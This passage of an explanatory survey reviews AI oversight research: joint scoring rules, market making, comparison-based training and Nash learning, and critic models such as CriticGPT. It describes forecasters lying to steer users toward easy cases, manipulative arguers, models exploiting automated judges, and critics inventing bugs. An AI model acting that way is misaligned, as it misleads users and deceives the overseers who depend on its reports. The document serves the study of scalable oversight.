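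The safety result depends heavily on the forecasters sharing the same knowledge. Suppose the company averages the two forecasts, which Hudson proved is also safe with two fully informed forecasters and a user with ordinary preferences. But forecaster 2 knows nothing and says 0.5 about everything. Forecaster 1 cannot beat that guess on project A, where 0.5 happens to be right, but on B it would win by (0.5 − 0.9)² = 0.16. So it reports that A has no chance. The average for A falls to 0.25, which makes A look worth $2.5 million, while B's average of 0.7 makes B look worth $2.8 million. The company takes B, so forecaster 1 again gains by steering the decision.

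Hudson was less concerned about this when both forecasters are part of the same model and so have the same information. But two copies that always give identical answers score zero whatever those answers are, so a model that predicts that its copy will give the same answer has no incentive to be honest. The incentive exists only if each copy treats the other's answer as fixed.

The list of actions must also be detailed enough. If a diner asks which restaurant to visit without mentioning dishes, a forecaster can push the diner toward a cheap order by predicting a disappointing meal. Detailed lists get long, but Hudson showed that the user can search them by repeated halving, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million actions.

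Boeken and colleagues suggested removing the unpredictability in a different way, by scoring a forecaster on an unbiased estimate of the gap between its forecast and the true probabilities. For a yes-or-no event with forecast p and true probability q, one can take two independent cases that received the same forecast and multiply their errors. That product averages (p − q)², with no q(1 − q) term and no need for a rival. Because the method requires similar cases, it suits a hospital with many similar patients better than a company launching one product.

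### What the toy experiments found

Hudson tested joint scoring in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated user tended to choose whichever action looked best. To maximize the forecaster's incentive to steer the user, Hudson let the training algorithm adjust the forecaster based on how its forecasts changed the user's choice.

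With one forecaster, accuracy on the chosen actions rose the most. Accuracy across all actions improved at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. The forecaster had learned to lead the user toward easy cases. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy and the benefit to the user kept rising.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with a forecaster that had already learned to steer and compared three treatments: scoring it against an identical copy, scoring it against a slightly different version of itself, and blocking the part of the training signal that passed through the user's choice. Scoring against the slightly different version reduced steering the fastest and the most. Scoring against the identical copy did about as well as blocking the signal, because the two produce nearly the same adjustments. This comparison bears on whether the method is worth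 adopting, because Hudson had to build the harmful signal into the experiment, and leaving it out removes much of the problem.

### Predicting where an argument will end

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making*, a forum post from June 2020, also pairs a predictor with a second model, but the thing to predict is a person's opinion. For a yes-or-no question, the game works as follows:

1. The predictor estimates how likely the judge will think "yes" is at the end of the game.
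2. An arguer sees the estimate and writes whatever it expects to move it furthest.
3. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new estimate. The two models repeat these steps until the estimate stops moving.
4. The judge reads all the arguments and gives a final probability.

In each round, the predictor loses points according to how far its estimate was from the judge's final view, and the arguer earns points according to how far its latest argument moved that estimate. After training, the developers discard the arguer and keep the predictor, which should by then state at once what the judge would believe after hearing everything relevant. Hubinger compared this to a market in which traders can influence the event they bet on. The arguments correspond to the traders' manipulations, and if the price is stable, no available manipulation would shift it much.

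In debate, two AIs defend rival answers and each tries to win. Hubinger's arguer switches sides, arguing for "yes" when the estimate is too low and "no" when it is too high. He expected the result of his game to reflect every argument that might convince the judge, whereas debate would reflect only the best cases for the two most convincing positions. Both games fail if false arguments persuade the judge better than true ones.

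The scheme resembles Katja Grace's 2014 proposal for buying the truth from a liar by paying the liar whenever new information changes the buyer's mind. Christiano had given up on Grace's version because a patient liar would split its information into tiny pieces. Such a liar could also raise an estimate from 50% to 90% with a misleading claim, then get paid again for correcting it. Hubinger proposed training both models to optimize only for the current round. He considered this an advantage over debate, since it should be easier to detect whether a model plans ahead at all than how far ahead it plans. The predictor also has an incentive to skew its estimates, because they influence which arguments the judge hears. Hubinger wanted it to ignore that influence, as a counterfactual oracle would, which raises the same hard training problem as the erasure scheme.

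A commenter objected that the judge has to reach the right answer unaided. If the judge can only check the sum of two numbers at a time and the question is the total of a list of 1,000, the judge cannot trust the arguer's subtotals, so the arguments have to cover the whole list. In debate, an opponent can point to the bad subtotal, so about ten steps are enough. Hubinger replied that the arguer could cite the predictor's own estimates for each half of the list. The commenter thought such support might be circular. A judge who can check only the algebra might accept "8 − 5 = 2" because "2 + 5 = 8", and accept "2 + 5 = 8" because "8 − 5 = 2". Both said they would like to see experiments.

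### Who has tested market making

Few people have tried market making. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) called for trials of debate, market making and a third method, but market making received far less attention. In 2025, the AI Alignment Forum's index page *Market making (AI safety technique)* was still a stub with three posts, including Hubinger's original. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, built software for comparing many protocols and demonstrated it on debate. For a 2024 course project, *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, Holmes got open-weight language models to play both roles but did not implement the training.

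Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test, in *From Competition to Coordination*. They prompted 16 language models to play the game on questions about facts, common sense and ethics, with the same model in both roles and at most ten rounds. Qwen models gained about six percentage points on four of the question sets and ten on the fifth. The GPT and Llama families mostly gained one to five points on average but lost about one on questions of justice. OpenAI's two open-weight models got worse on four of the five sets.

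These results provide little evidence about Hubinger's proposal. Nobody trained the models, so the incentives that are supposed to produce honesty never operated. There was also no separate judge whose opinion the predictor had to forecast. The predictor revised its own answer after receiving objections. Gho and colleagues compared the final answer with the model's first attempt, so some of the gain could come from extra rounds of reasoning. They also assumed that both players acted in good faith, which is the assumption an oversight game is supposed to make unnecessary.

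Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, extended the theory from yes-or-no forecasts to decisions in general. In one example, a claim raises a buyer's estimate of some event from 10% to 40%, and further context would lower it to 20%. A seller paid for the immediate change in the buyer's estimate reveals the claim and withholds the context. They propose letting the buyer get information about the information on offer before deciding what it is worth. They built a working server for such a market, but describe their method for training AI models as imperfect.

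### Competing to show what matters

The newest descendant of these games, *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, dated December 1, 2026), uses competition to choose which information a judge should see. The first agent offers a short selection, and the second can add to it. If the addition changes the judge's decision, the first agent loses a large amount of reward to the second. The first agent therefore does best by offering the shortest selection for which no addition would change the decision. Hudson and colleagues proved that no reward for a single agent can achieve this in general, because the judge cannot tell a complete summary from one that leaves out something important. They cite Grace's scheme as an ancestor, since both reward changing somebody's mind.

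In the first experiment, a model chose which pixels of a handwritten digit to reveal. It learned to show about 35 of the 784, and the judge still named the digit correctly from those more than 98.5% of the time. In a second, more practical experiment, language models picked unit tests, small checks that run a program on a given input, to help a judge decide which of two programs was better. When simply asked for tests, Claude Opus 5 supplied nearly 14. When told to act as if it were playing the game, it supplied fewer, and the judge chose correctly more often than with any of the ordinary prompts.

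Hudson and colleagues also trained eight open-weight models with the game's rewards. Six came to use fewer tests, and the judge's accuracy fell significantly for only one of the eight. The smallest model used many more tests, apparently because the task was too hard for it to learn the game. The experiment trained language models with a joint score, which the earlier work had not done. But choosing a test does not change whether a program works, so the experiment does not show whether joint scoring would stop a language model from steering events.

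### Why joint scoring has found little use

The extra computation needed for a second forecast is probably not the main reason the method was not widely adopted. Hudson got both forecasts from a single model, and in equilibrium the user can rely on either forecaster alone, so a successfully trained model would not need its rival in use.

A better explanation is that developers rarely train language models on the consequences of their own forecasts. A model that learns from existing text, or from past events with known results, cannot change the answers it is scored on. Hudson replies that steering could still appear. A model might search for the forecast with the best expected score, companies might keep whichever product looks most accurate, or a model trained on history might behave differently once it has influence. These worries are reasonable, but Hudson has not shown any of them happening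 in a language model, and developers have little reason to fix a problem that has not appeared.

Market making needs two trained models, a judge's verdict after a long exchange, and some way to verify that neither model plans ahead. Its absence from commercial products is weak evidence against it because, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using any scalable oversight protocol in production.

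Joint scoring would become more necessary if developers began training models on the results of forecasts that customers had acted on. In the discussion of *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, a forum version of the work, Hudson suggested preparing for this by including simulated decisions by simple AI systems in a model's early training. The risk is that the model learns not to steer decisions in the simulations but still steers them elsewhere. Hudson thought that would be a somewhat unnatural lesson, but nobody has run the experiment.

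## What became of letting two agents compete for the overseer's preference?

Joint scoring needs events that show which forecaster was right. No event shows which of two essays is better, so the reward has to come from somebody's opinion. Christiano proposed a competition for such tasks in which the overseer only has to say which of two options is better. He described it in a blog post, preserved on Arbital as *Optimizing with comparisons*, and used it again in a post on designing rewards.

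### The comparison game

Two agents receive the same task and propose actions a and a′, which could be essays, plans or moves in a game. The overseer returns a number C(a, a′) between −1 and 1, which is positive if a is better and negative if a′ is better. The first agent's reward is C(a, a′) and the second agent's is C(a′, a). The comparison is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping the two actions only flips the sign:

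C(a′, a) = −C(a, a′)

The game is therefore zero-sum. One model can play both sides by producing two answers to the same task. Training then adjusts the model so that the first answer would do better against the second, which is treated as fixed. Christiano considered this a very simple change to existing training procedures.

He preferred comparisons to scores because he found scores hard to give. When he imagined rating an action between 0 and 1, his rating depended on what the system was capable of and what else it could have done. Scores also have to be sensitive enough to reward small improvements yet consistent over time, and it is hard for a person to manage both.

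Christiano gave the example of judging how a cup of coffee would affect Alice's life. An overseer might estimate her happiness in a year if she drinks it and if she doesn't, then subtract. Both estimates are very uncertain and the coffee changes almost nothing, so the result is mostly error. An overseer who compares the two options directly can ignore everything they have in common. Christiano hoped that the error in a direct comparison would depend on the size of the difference between the options, so that even a small difference could be detected.

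If the overseer's preferences are consistent, the game leads both agents to the best action, just as a score would. If they are inconsistent, there may be no best action, but the game still has an equilibrium if the agents can choose at random. In equilibrium, neither agent plays an action if some alternative would do better in every comparison. Christiano called this equilibrium the "only possibly-sensible solution" for preferences given as comparisons, but added that it still might not be sensible. He thought it was good enough for most of the uses he had in mind.

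### Three answers in a cycle

Suppose the overseer is a panel of three readers who vote on a brief answer, a detailed one and a friendly one. They rank them as follows:

- Ann: brief, detailed, friendly
- Ben: detailed, friendly, brief
- Carla: friendly, brief, detailed

Each reader is consistent, but the panel is not. Two of the three prefer brief to detailed, two prefer detailed to friendly, and two prefer friendly to brief. If C is the share of readers who prefer the first answer minus the share who prefer the second, the agent choosing the row gets these payoffs:

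| | Brief | Detailed | Friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Brief** | 0 | +1/3 | −1/3 |
| **Detailed** | −1/3 | 0 | +1/3 |
| **Friendly** | +1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

An agent that always gives the brief answer loses to a rival that always gives the friendly one, and an agent that always gives either of the other two answers can be beaten in the same way. An agent that gives each answer a third of the time averages a score of zero against any rival. As in rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both agents to do this.

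No numerical reward can represent the panel's preferences, because brief answers would have to score higher than detailed ones, detailed higher than friendly, and friendly higher than brief. The best fit gives all three the same score, which implies that the readers are evenly split on every pair, when in fact they are split two to one. Equal scores also give an agent no reason to mix its answers, since always being brief scores as well as anything else.

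A small imbalance among the readers breaks the tie. Suppose the panel grows to 100 readers, of whom 34 share Ann's ranking, 33 share Ben's and 33 share Carla's. The brief answer now gets the highest score because it wins slightly more votes in total than the others. An agent that maximizes the score will always give the brief answer, even though 66 of the 100 readers prefer the friendly answer to it. The equilibrium hardly changes: 34% brief, 32% detailed and 34% friendly.

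*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) uses a similar example to argue that the equilibrium better reflects a varied population. The contrast is smaller in practice because RLHF usually penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point, so a tiny lead in score would not eliminate the other two answers.

### How comparisons became scores

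Christiano was also first author on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), written with Leike and colleagues, which established comparisons as the standard data for RLHF. Its agents played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent and chose the better one, typically within three to five seconds. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

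Christiano and colleagues then used the choices to fit a single numerical reward. They assumed the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for turning comparisons into scores:

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, and the prediction depends only on the difference between them. If the rewards are equal, the chance that a person prefers clip 1 is 50%. It rises to 73% if clip 1 leads by one point and to 88% if it leads by two. Elo ratings in chess predict the winner of a match in a similar way. A neural network learned rewards that made the contractors' choices as probable as possible, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent, which had no rival, to maximize those rewards.

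With a learned reward, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. But saving human time didn't require the network to score one clip at a time. The Arbital post had suggested training a model to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer, then using its comparisons to train the agent. Christiano described this as probably the most important application of the idea.

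A single score is more convenient, though, because it works with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm and the agent needs to produce only one output to get a reward. If people's preferences are consistent, dropping the game loses nothing in theory, because the highest-scoring behavior is also the equilibrium. Language model developers adopted the same approach, including OpenAI for the models that led to ChatGPT. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method from 2023, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption.

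### The game returns

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and co-authors with the first study of the game as a goal for RLHF. Munos and colleagues then applied it to a language model, under the name Nash learning from human feedback. Their preference model reads two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer the first. The objective is to find

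π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

where π is a policy, meaning the probabilities with which a model gives each possible answer, and P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a person prefers an answer from π to one from π′. In words, the goal is the policy with the best result against its most dangerous rival. Since the rival could be an identical copy, that result can't exceed 50%, and the equilibrium policy achieves it. Munos and colleagues also penalized both players for moving away from the initial model, and proved that the game then has exactly one equilibrium.

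A model trained repeatedly against its current version may not reach the equilibrium, because its answers can cycle from brief to friendly to detailed and back to brief. The average of all its past versions does approach the equilibrium, but keeping many copies of a large language model is impractical. Munos and colleagues proposed Nash-MD, an algorithm that instead trains the model against a blend of its current and initial versions. They proved that the latest version then approaches the equilibrium of the penalized game, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T rounds. The proof covers policies stored as a table of probabilities, not neural networks.

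Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summarizing Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 language model as the final judge. Summaries from the best Nash-MD model beat those from an RLHF model 59.8% of the time. Models trained against other blends of the current and initial models won as little as 28.4% of the time. A model trained by pure self-play won 48.9%, and one trained only against the initial model won 14.8%. Munos and colleagues warned that this was not a fair comparison with RLHF, because the two methods used different models of human preference and the quality of those models also matters.

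Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied the same objective without the penalty. Their main theorem shows that a single player is enough. If two copies start out identical and learn by the same rule, the symmetry of the game keeps them identical, so there is no need to train the second. Christiano had noted that one system could play both sides, and Swamy and colleagues proved that this converges. Their method rewards a behavior y according to how well it does against the agent's own behavior:

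r(y) = E[P(y, y′)], with y′ drawn from the current policy

P runs from −1 to 1 here, like Christiano's C. In a test with three options and cyclic preferences, the method found the equilibrium almost exactly, while training with a reward model usually led to always choosing the same option. In another test, a simulated robot ant moved on a plane, with cyclic preferences over directions. During training, its finishing points swept around full circles, as the equilibrium requires. But when Swamy and colleagues randomly corrupted some of the preference labels, their method did noticeably worse than a reward model on some tasks, probably because a reward model averages out errors. They ran no experiments on language models.

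Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, developed a version for language models, known as SPPO. It has the same objective as Nash learning, again without the penalty. In each round, the model writes several answers to a prompt x, a judge compares them, and training moves the model toward

π_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x) · exp(η P(y ≻ π_t | x))

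This rule makes an answer more likely if it usually beats the model's other answers and less likely if it usually loses. The number η sets the step size.

Wu and colleagues tested SPPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. They reported a win rate corrected for length, because such judges tend to favor long answers. SPPO raised this rate by more than 11 percentage points, to 28.53% for the open-weight model Mistral-7B and 38.77% for Llama-3-8B. The judge during training was also a language model, with only 0.4 billion parameters. No person compared answers at either stage, so the results show that training on one automated judge's preferences can raise a model's win rate with another automated judge.

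### The game in 2025 and 2026

Later methods have achieved higher scores, but so have methods without a game. These are length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo for versions of Llama-3-8B:

| Method | Plays a game? | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO (2024) | Yes | 38.8% |
| INPO | Yes | 42.6% |
| SimPO (2024) | No | 44.7% |
| S-SPPO (2026) | Yes | 47.5% |

The figures for INPO and SimPO come from *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026). The last figure comes from *S-SPPO* (2026), which adds a calibration step because ordinary self-play often collapses rapidly. The methods differ in their starting models and training judges, so the ranking shows only that a conventional method can compete with the game-based ones.

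Tsai and colleagues also reimplemented Direct Nash Optimization, a 2024 method. Its exact form provably approaches the equilibrium, but the proof does not cover the practical form. In the practical form, the model being trained writes five answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o rates them, along with an answer of its own, on a scale from 0 to 6. The model then learns to prefer the highly rated answers to those rated clearly lower, which is DPO repeated on fresh answers. The ratings also remove the original reason for the game, since preferences based on a single scale cannot form a cycle.

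The method still improved the benchmark results. Over three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral 7B's rose from 6.8% to 18.4%. Llama's average answer grew from 2,237 to 3,786 characters, and Mistral's from 1,375 to 7,506. GPT-4o was the teacher, the opponent and the final judge, so part of the gain may reflect GPT-4o's preferences. Tsai and colleagues also tried SPPO, which left Llama slightly worse, but they drew no conclusion from that result because they had barely tuned SPPO.

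Theorists are still working on whether the training can find the equilibrium. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found a possible instability in simple self-play and proposed a more stable version. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) observed that penalizing departures from the initial model also shifts the equilibrium. It proved that a known algorithm can reach the original equilibrium without the penalty, provided that some equilibrium gives every answer a nonzero probability. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that the standard methods may explore too little, and that their losses during learning can grow exponentially as the penalty gets weaker. Others have extended the game to image generators, as in *Towards General Preference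 Alignment* (2026).

### An idea found twice

The game in the machine learning papers did not come from alignment blogs. Neither Munos and colleagues nor Swamy and colleagues cite Christiano's posts on comparisons. Both cite the 2017 paper, but as the origin of the reward-model approach they wanted to replace.

Swamy and colleagues trace the equilibrium to social choice theory, which studies how to combine the preferences of a group. Germain Kreweras described it in a 1965 work as a way to choose when majority votes form a cycle. Social choice theorists call it a maximal lottery, and some machine learning researchers call it a von Neumann winner, as *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) notes. The second name comes from research on dueling bandits, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks two options and learns only which one won. Wu and colleagues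 took their goal from a 2015 paper in that field.

Christiano's post mentions neither field. It was on Arbital before that project ended in 2017, at least six years before Nash learning. So researchers found the idea twice, first in social choice theory and then in alignment writing, and the version that returned to machine learning came from social choice theory.

### When the overseer prefers the wrong answer

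Munos and colleagues suggested that optimizing preferences directly could help avoid reward hacking. This may be true of errors that arise from squeezing preferences into a single score, but it does not help with errors in the preferences themselves. Suppose, as in the informed oversight problem, that the overseer perceives an answer's true value U plus an error e. A comparison then measures

C(a, a′) = [U(a) + e(a)] − [U(a′) + e(a′)]

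If the overseer makes the same error in judging both answers, the error cancels, which is why comparisons help in the case of Alice's coffee. But an agent can still gain by making the overseer overrate its own answer. Its best strategy is to maximize the answer's true value plus the overseer's error (U + e), just as it would be with a single score. If a false but impressive answer wins every comparison, both agents give that answer at equilibrium.

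Automated judges make such mistakes. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which a program that gave the same specially crafted response to every AlpacaEval question had a win rate of 86.5%. Comparing answers may make the problem worse, since in one 2026 experiment models learned to exploit a judge faster when it compared pairs of answers than when it graded single answers.

The rival cannot correct these mistakes because it can only submit its own answer. In the earlier example of the two essay writers, one writer could expose the other's copying by showing the judge the original passage. In Christiano's comparison game, that writer can only offer a different essay, and the copier wins if the judge prefers the copied one.

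## What became of adversarial critics?

A critic is rewarded for finding fault with another player's answer and, unlike a player in Christiano's comparison game, produces no answer of its own. The earliest proposals for critics borrowed the design of generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and co-authors introduced in 2014 to generate realistic images.

A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into images. The discriminator receives a mix of real and generated images and estimates which are real. Training rewards the discriminator for guessing correctly and the generator for fooling it, so once the discriminator detects a flaw that marks images as generated, the generator has to remove it. In an interview for The Batch's *GAN Special Issue!*, Goodfellow recalled an earlier idea of using a discriminator to score a speech synthesis contest.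 He dropped it because contestants could have cheated too easily by tailoring their entries to that one network. In a GAN, the discriminator keeps learning, so tailoring images to its current weaknesses does not work for long.

### An imitator, a person and a distinguisher

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, another post preserved on Arbital, Christiano replaced the real images with a person's work. Hugh, the human overseer, carries out a task such as writing an explanatory document. Arthur, an AI, produces its own version. Eva, a second AI, sees both and guesses which is Hugh's. Eva gets one point for a correct guess and loses one for a wrong guess, and Arthur gets the opposite. If Eva is right a fraction a of the time, its average payoff is

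a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

This is zero when Eva can only guess at random, which is the best that Arthur can achieve against a competent distinguisher.

Christiano liked this game because Arthur only tries to pass for Hugh, not to bring about any result in the world or even to win approval. Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if Eva can recognize a catastrophic action, it will attribute the action to Arthur, who will lose the point.

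Plain imitation fails when the person, Hugh, works in a way that the AI, Arthur, cannot copy. Christiano's solution was to have Hugh cooperate. Hugh must always complete the task, but he tries to do it in a way that Eva will mistake for Arthur's. For example, if Arthur can write only short, simple sentences, Hugh writes the document that way too. Arthur can then learn any task that both of them can do in ways Eva cannot tell apart. Christiano called this the "intersection" of their abilities and warned that it could be much weaker than either. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, for instance, the intersection includes no way to move, even though both of them can.

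Having a person do every task would take too much labor, so Christiano combined the game with counterfactual oversight. For the few decisions that go to a person, Hugh studies the situation without seeing Arthur's choice and produces his own action, which Eva compares with Arthur's. Christiano also noted that Arthur and Eva have to stay roughly equal in strength, a practical difficulty GAN researchers had already met. If Eva wins every round, Arthur gets no reward for small improvements and has little to learn from.

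### The rival method that language models use

Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* compared this approach with an alternative. A distinguisher has the advantage of exposing outright failure. If people always solve the Sudoku puzzles they are given and the imitator cannot, the distinguisher can detect the difference by checking the grid. But the imitator can still differ from people in ways the distinguisher cannot detect, as with the hidden messages in cat pictures.

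The page's alternative, retrodiction, has no second player. The imitator assigns a probability to every possible answer, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. A probability of 1/2 scores −0.69 and a probability of 1/100 scores −4.6. Hidden messages bring no benefit, because shifting probability toward doctored answers lowers the probability of real ones. However, nobody can guarantee that an efficient imitator of this kind exists for every task people can do, and the score does not measure how good the imitation is in absolute terms.

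Language models learn mainly by the second method. A model learning to predict the next word of human text receives this score for each word. The language-model critics described below all started from such models.

Adversarial imitation had more success in control problems such as simulated movement. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) showed how to learn a behavior from an expert's examples without first working out what reward the expert was pursuing. *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors* (2017) noted that this method can learn more robust controllers from fewer demonstrations than ordinary supervised learning. But the method is harder to train, and it tends to reproduce a few of the demonstrated behaviors and neglect the rest.

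### From a verdict to a reason

Eva's verdict is a single number. An overseer who simply accepts it has to trust Eva instead of Arthur, which may be no improvement. Christiano wanted more from Eva because Hugh has to know how Eva tells him apart from Arthur. Christiano suggested giving Hugh detailed feedback so that he could learn by trial and error, making Eva's model transparent, or training Eva to explain its judgments. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* adds that Hugh needs to understand only the model Eva has learned, which he can inspect, and not every model Eva might learn.

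Explanations are even more useful to an overseer who has to grade the work, such as the judge of the copied essay. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, described the benefit using an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve and to check. Suppose H(x, y, c) is 1 if a person judges that critique c identifies a real flaw in answer y to question x, and 0 otherwise. Training can then look for an answer y such that

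H(x, y, c) = 0 for every critique c

The person only has to evaluate critiques of the answer, not the answer itself. This helps when a flaw is easier to confirm than to find, as with most bugs in code. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that flaws aren't always easier to confirm. Judging a criticism of a climate plan may require answering a difficult economic question, which may in turn require predicting the effects of climate change.

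Some later proposals kept the evaluator that only gives scores. In oversight leagues, proposed in a 2022 forum post, an evaluator and an agent improve against each other, and the agent's failed attempts provide an endless supply of examples of what people do not want. A commenter objected that many different evaluators could reject all those examples and still differ on what people do want. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on oversight leagues.

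### Critics of summaries

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained critics on a modest task. Labelers wrote more than 6,000 questions about over 2,000 short texts. Each question asked for a summary of some aspect of the text, such as a story's setting. One model learned to write the summaries, predict whether a summary had flaws, describe a flaw, judge whether a critique was helpful, and revise the summary. It learned all of this by imitating human examples and labels. A typical critique pointed out that a summary had placed a story in a medieval kingdom without mentioning that the kingdom was in a video game.

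In the main experiment, people listed every flaw they could find in a summary, with or without eight critiques from the model. People with the critiques listed about 50% more flaws, but they might have been accepting bad suggestions. To check this, Saunders and colleagues had labelers write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they planted in each. These labelers later judged which of their planted flaws other people had found, and whether the other criticisms were valid.

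| | Without model critiques | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| **Model-written summaries in which people found a flaw** | 54% | 78% |
| **Planted flaws that people found** | 27% | 45% |
| **Criticisms of misleading summaries that were valid** | 73% | 71% |

The critiques helped people find many more of the planted flaws, and the share of valid criticisms hardly changed. But people still missed more than half of the planted flaws, in a task that took about ten minutes at most. Some of the model's critiques were also trivial. In one randomly chosen example, a summary of Mike Pompeo's views on human rights misspelled "principles" as "principals". All five of the model's distinct critiques were about this mistake, and two proposed the wrong correction.

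Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better at criticizing their own summaries, even though those summaries had fewer obvious flaws. They did not know whether this would still be true if reinforcement learning trained both the writer and the critic, as happens in an adversarial game but did not happen in their experiment.

### Recognizing a flaw and stating it

A critic does not help with flaws that it detects but does not describe. Saunders and colleagues looked for such flaws by having a model write two answers to a question and choosing between them in two ways. In the first, they kept the answer that the model rated less likely to be flawed. In the second, the model critiqued each answer, a person rated how serious the criticisms were, and they kept the answer with the less serious criticisms. If the model described every flaw it detected, the second method should do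 at least as well as the first.

Critiques did worse on summaries, and the gap did not shrink as models grew. On artificial tasks with known answers, they did worse on logic puzzles but better on addition and reading comprehension, probably because a perfect checker replaced the person and rejected the model's false criticisms.

The gap may be harmless, since the model might recognize the style of a careless labeler and guess that the summary is poor without identifying a flaw. It would be more worrying if some flaws were hard to explain in a way a person would accept. Training on critiques would then fail to penalize those flaws, and answers containing them would look fine to the overseer.

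Saunders and colleagues also tested a very short debate of one answer and one critique. The model had to tell an honest summary from a misleading one. It was less accurate when it compared how helpful its critiques seemed than when it rated the summaries directly. Choosing the best of more critiques improved accuracy, but it seemed to level off below that of the direct ratings. The researchers suspected that their measure of helpfulness favored nitpicks over serious flaws.

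### CriticGPT and the planted bugs

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a stronger critic at OpenAI on computer code. They called it CriticGPT, and it belonged to the GPT-4 family. Most of its training data came from a procedure they called tampering:

1. A contractor takes code that ChatGPT wrote and inserts a subtle bug.
2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had just caught it while reviewing the code.
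3. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
4. The contractor ranks several critiques of the altered code, already knowing what a good critique should mention.

McAleese and colleagues then used these rankings to train the critic with RLHF. In one test, ChatGPT had written a function that was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that files in any other folder whose path began the same way would also pass the check.

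CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who took a median of about 50 minutes per review. McAleese and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews and partly to gaps in their specialist knowledge. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time when the code contained ChatGPT's own mistakes, and over 80% of the time when the bugs had been inserted.

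McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", most of it not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem and a second reviewer checked the answer using its critique, the reviewer found a serious flaw in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings in only 6% of cases. Some of the difference may come from which answers CriticGPT flagged for review, but flagging is also useful when people can check only a small fraction of the data.

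In the most demanding experiment, contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed all the problem's tests and one that failed. They had 20 minutes to identify the correct one without running the code, and the critiques did not significantly improve their accuracy. This matters for oversight because people most need help with hard problems like these, and the critic helped least with them. McAleese and colleagues suspected that the critic was at a disadvantage, because they had sampled ChatGPT many times to get solutions to such hard problems but gave the critic only one attempt at each solution.

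They also did not test whether critiques lead to a better final model, because that would have required expensive separate training runs. They assumed that catching more bugs produces better training data, but noted that a critic could introduce its own consistent biases.

### Bugs that were not there

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. It did so less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people. The problem is hard to avoid because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. McAleese and colleagues dealt with this by generating 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and choosing the one with the highest value of

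r + λn

Here r is the reward model's score, n is the number of passages the critique flags, and λ sets how much to favor longer critiques. With a higher λ, critiques catch more bugs but also produce more false alarms. The researchers did not know which setting would be best for training.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft often deleted some of its comments. The combined reviews caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer invented problems. But filtering out invented problems depends on people being able to recognize them, which will be harder when they can't understand the code.

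### What a missing opponent costs

In a GAN, the critic learns from mistakes made by its opponent, the generator. For CriticGPT, contractors wrote the bugs it learned from. The process was adversarial in a limited way, because the bugs had to get past an existing critic, which McAleese and colleagues updated twice during several months of data collection. But no model was trained to write code with bugs that CriticGPT would miss. The 2022 summary critic had no trained opponent either.

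Training critics on inserted bugs was much more stable because nobody had to keep two learning systems evenly matched. Contractors also agreed more often about which critique was better when they knew what the bug was. Critics trained without any inserted bugs performed far worse.

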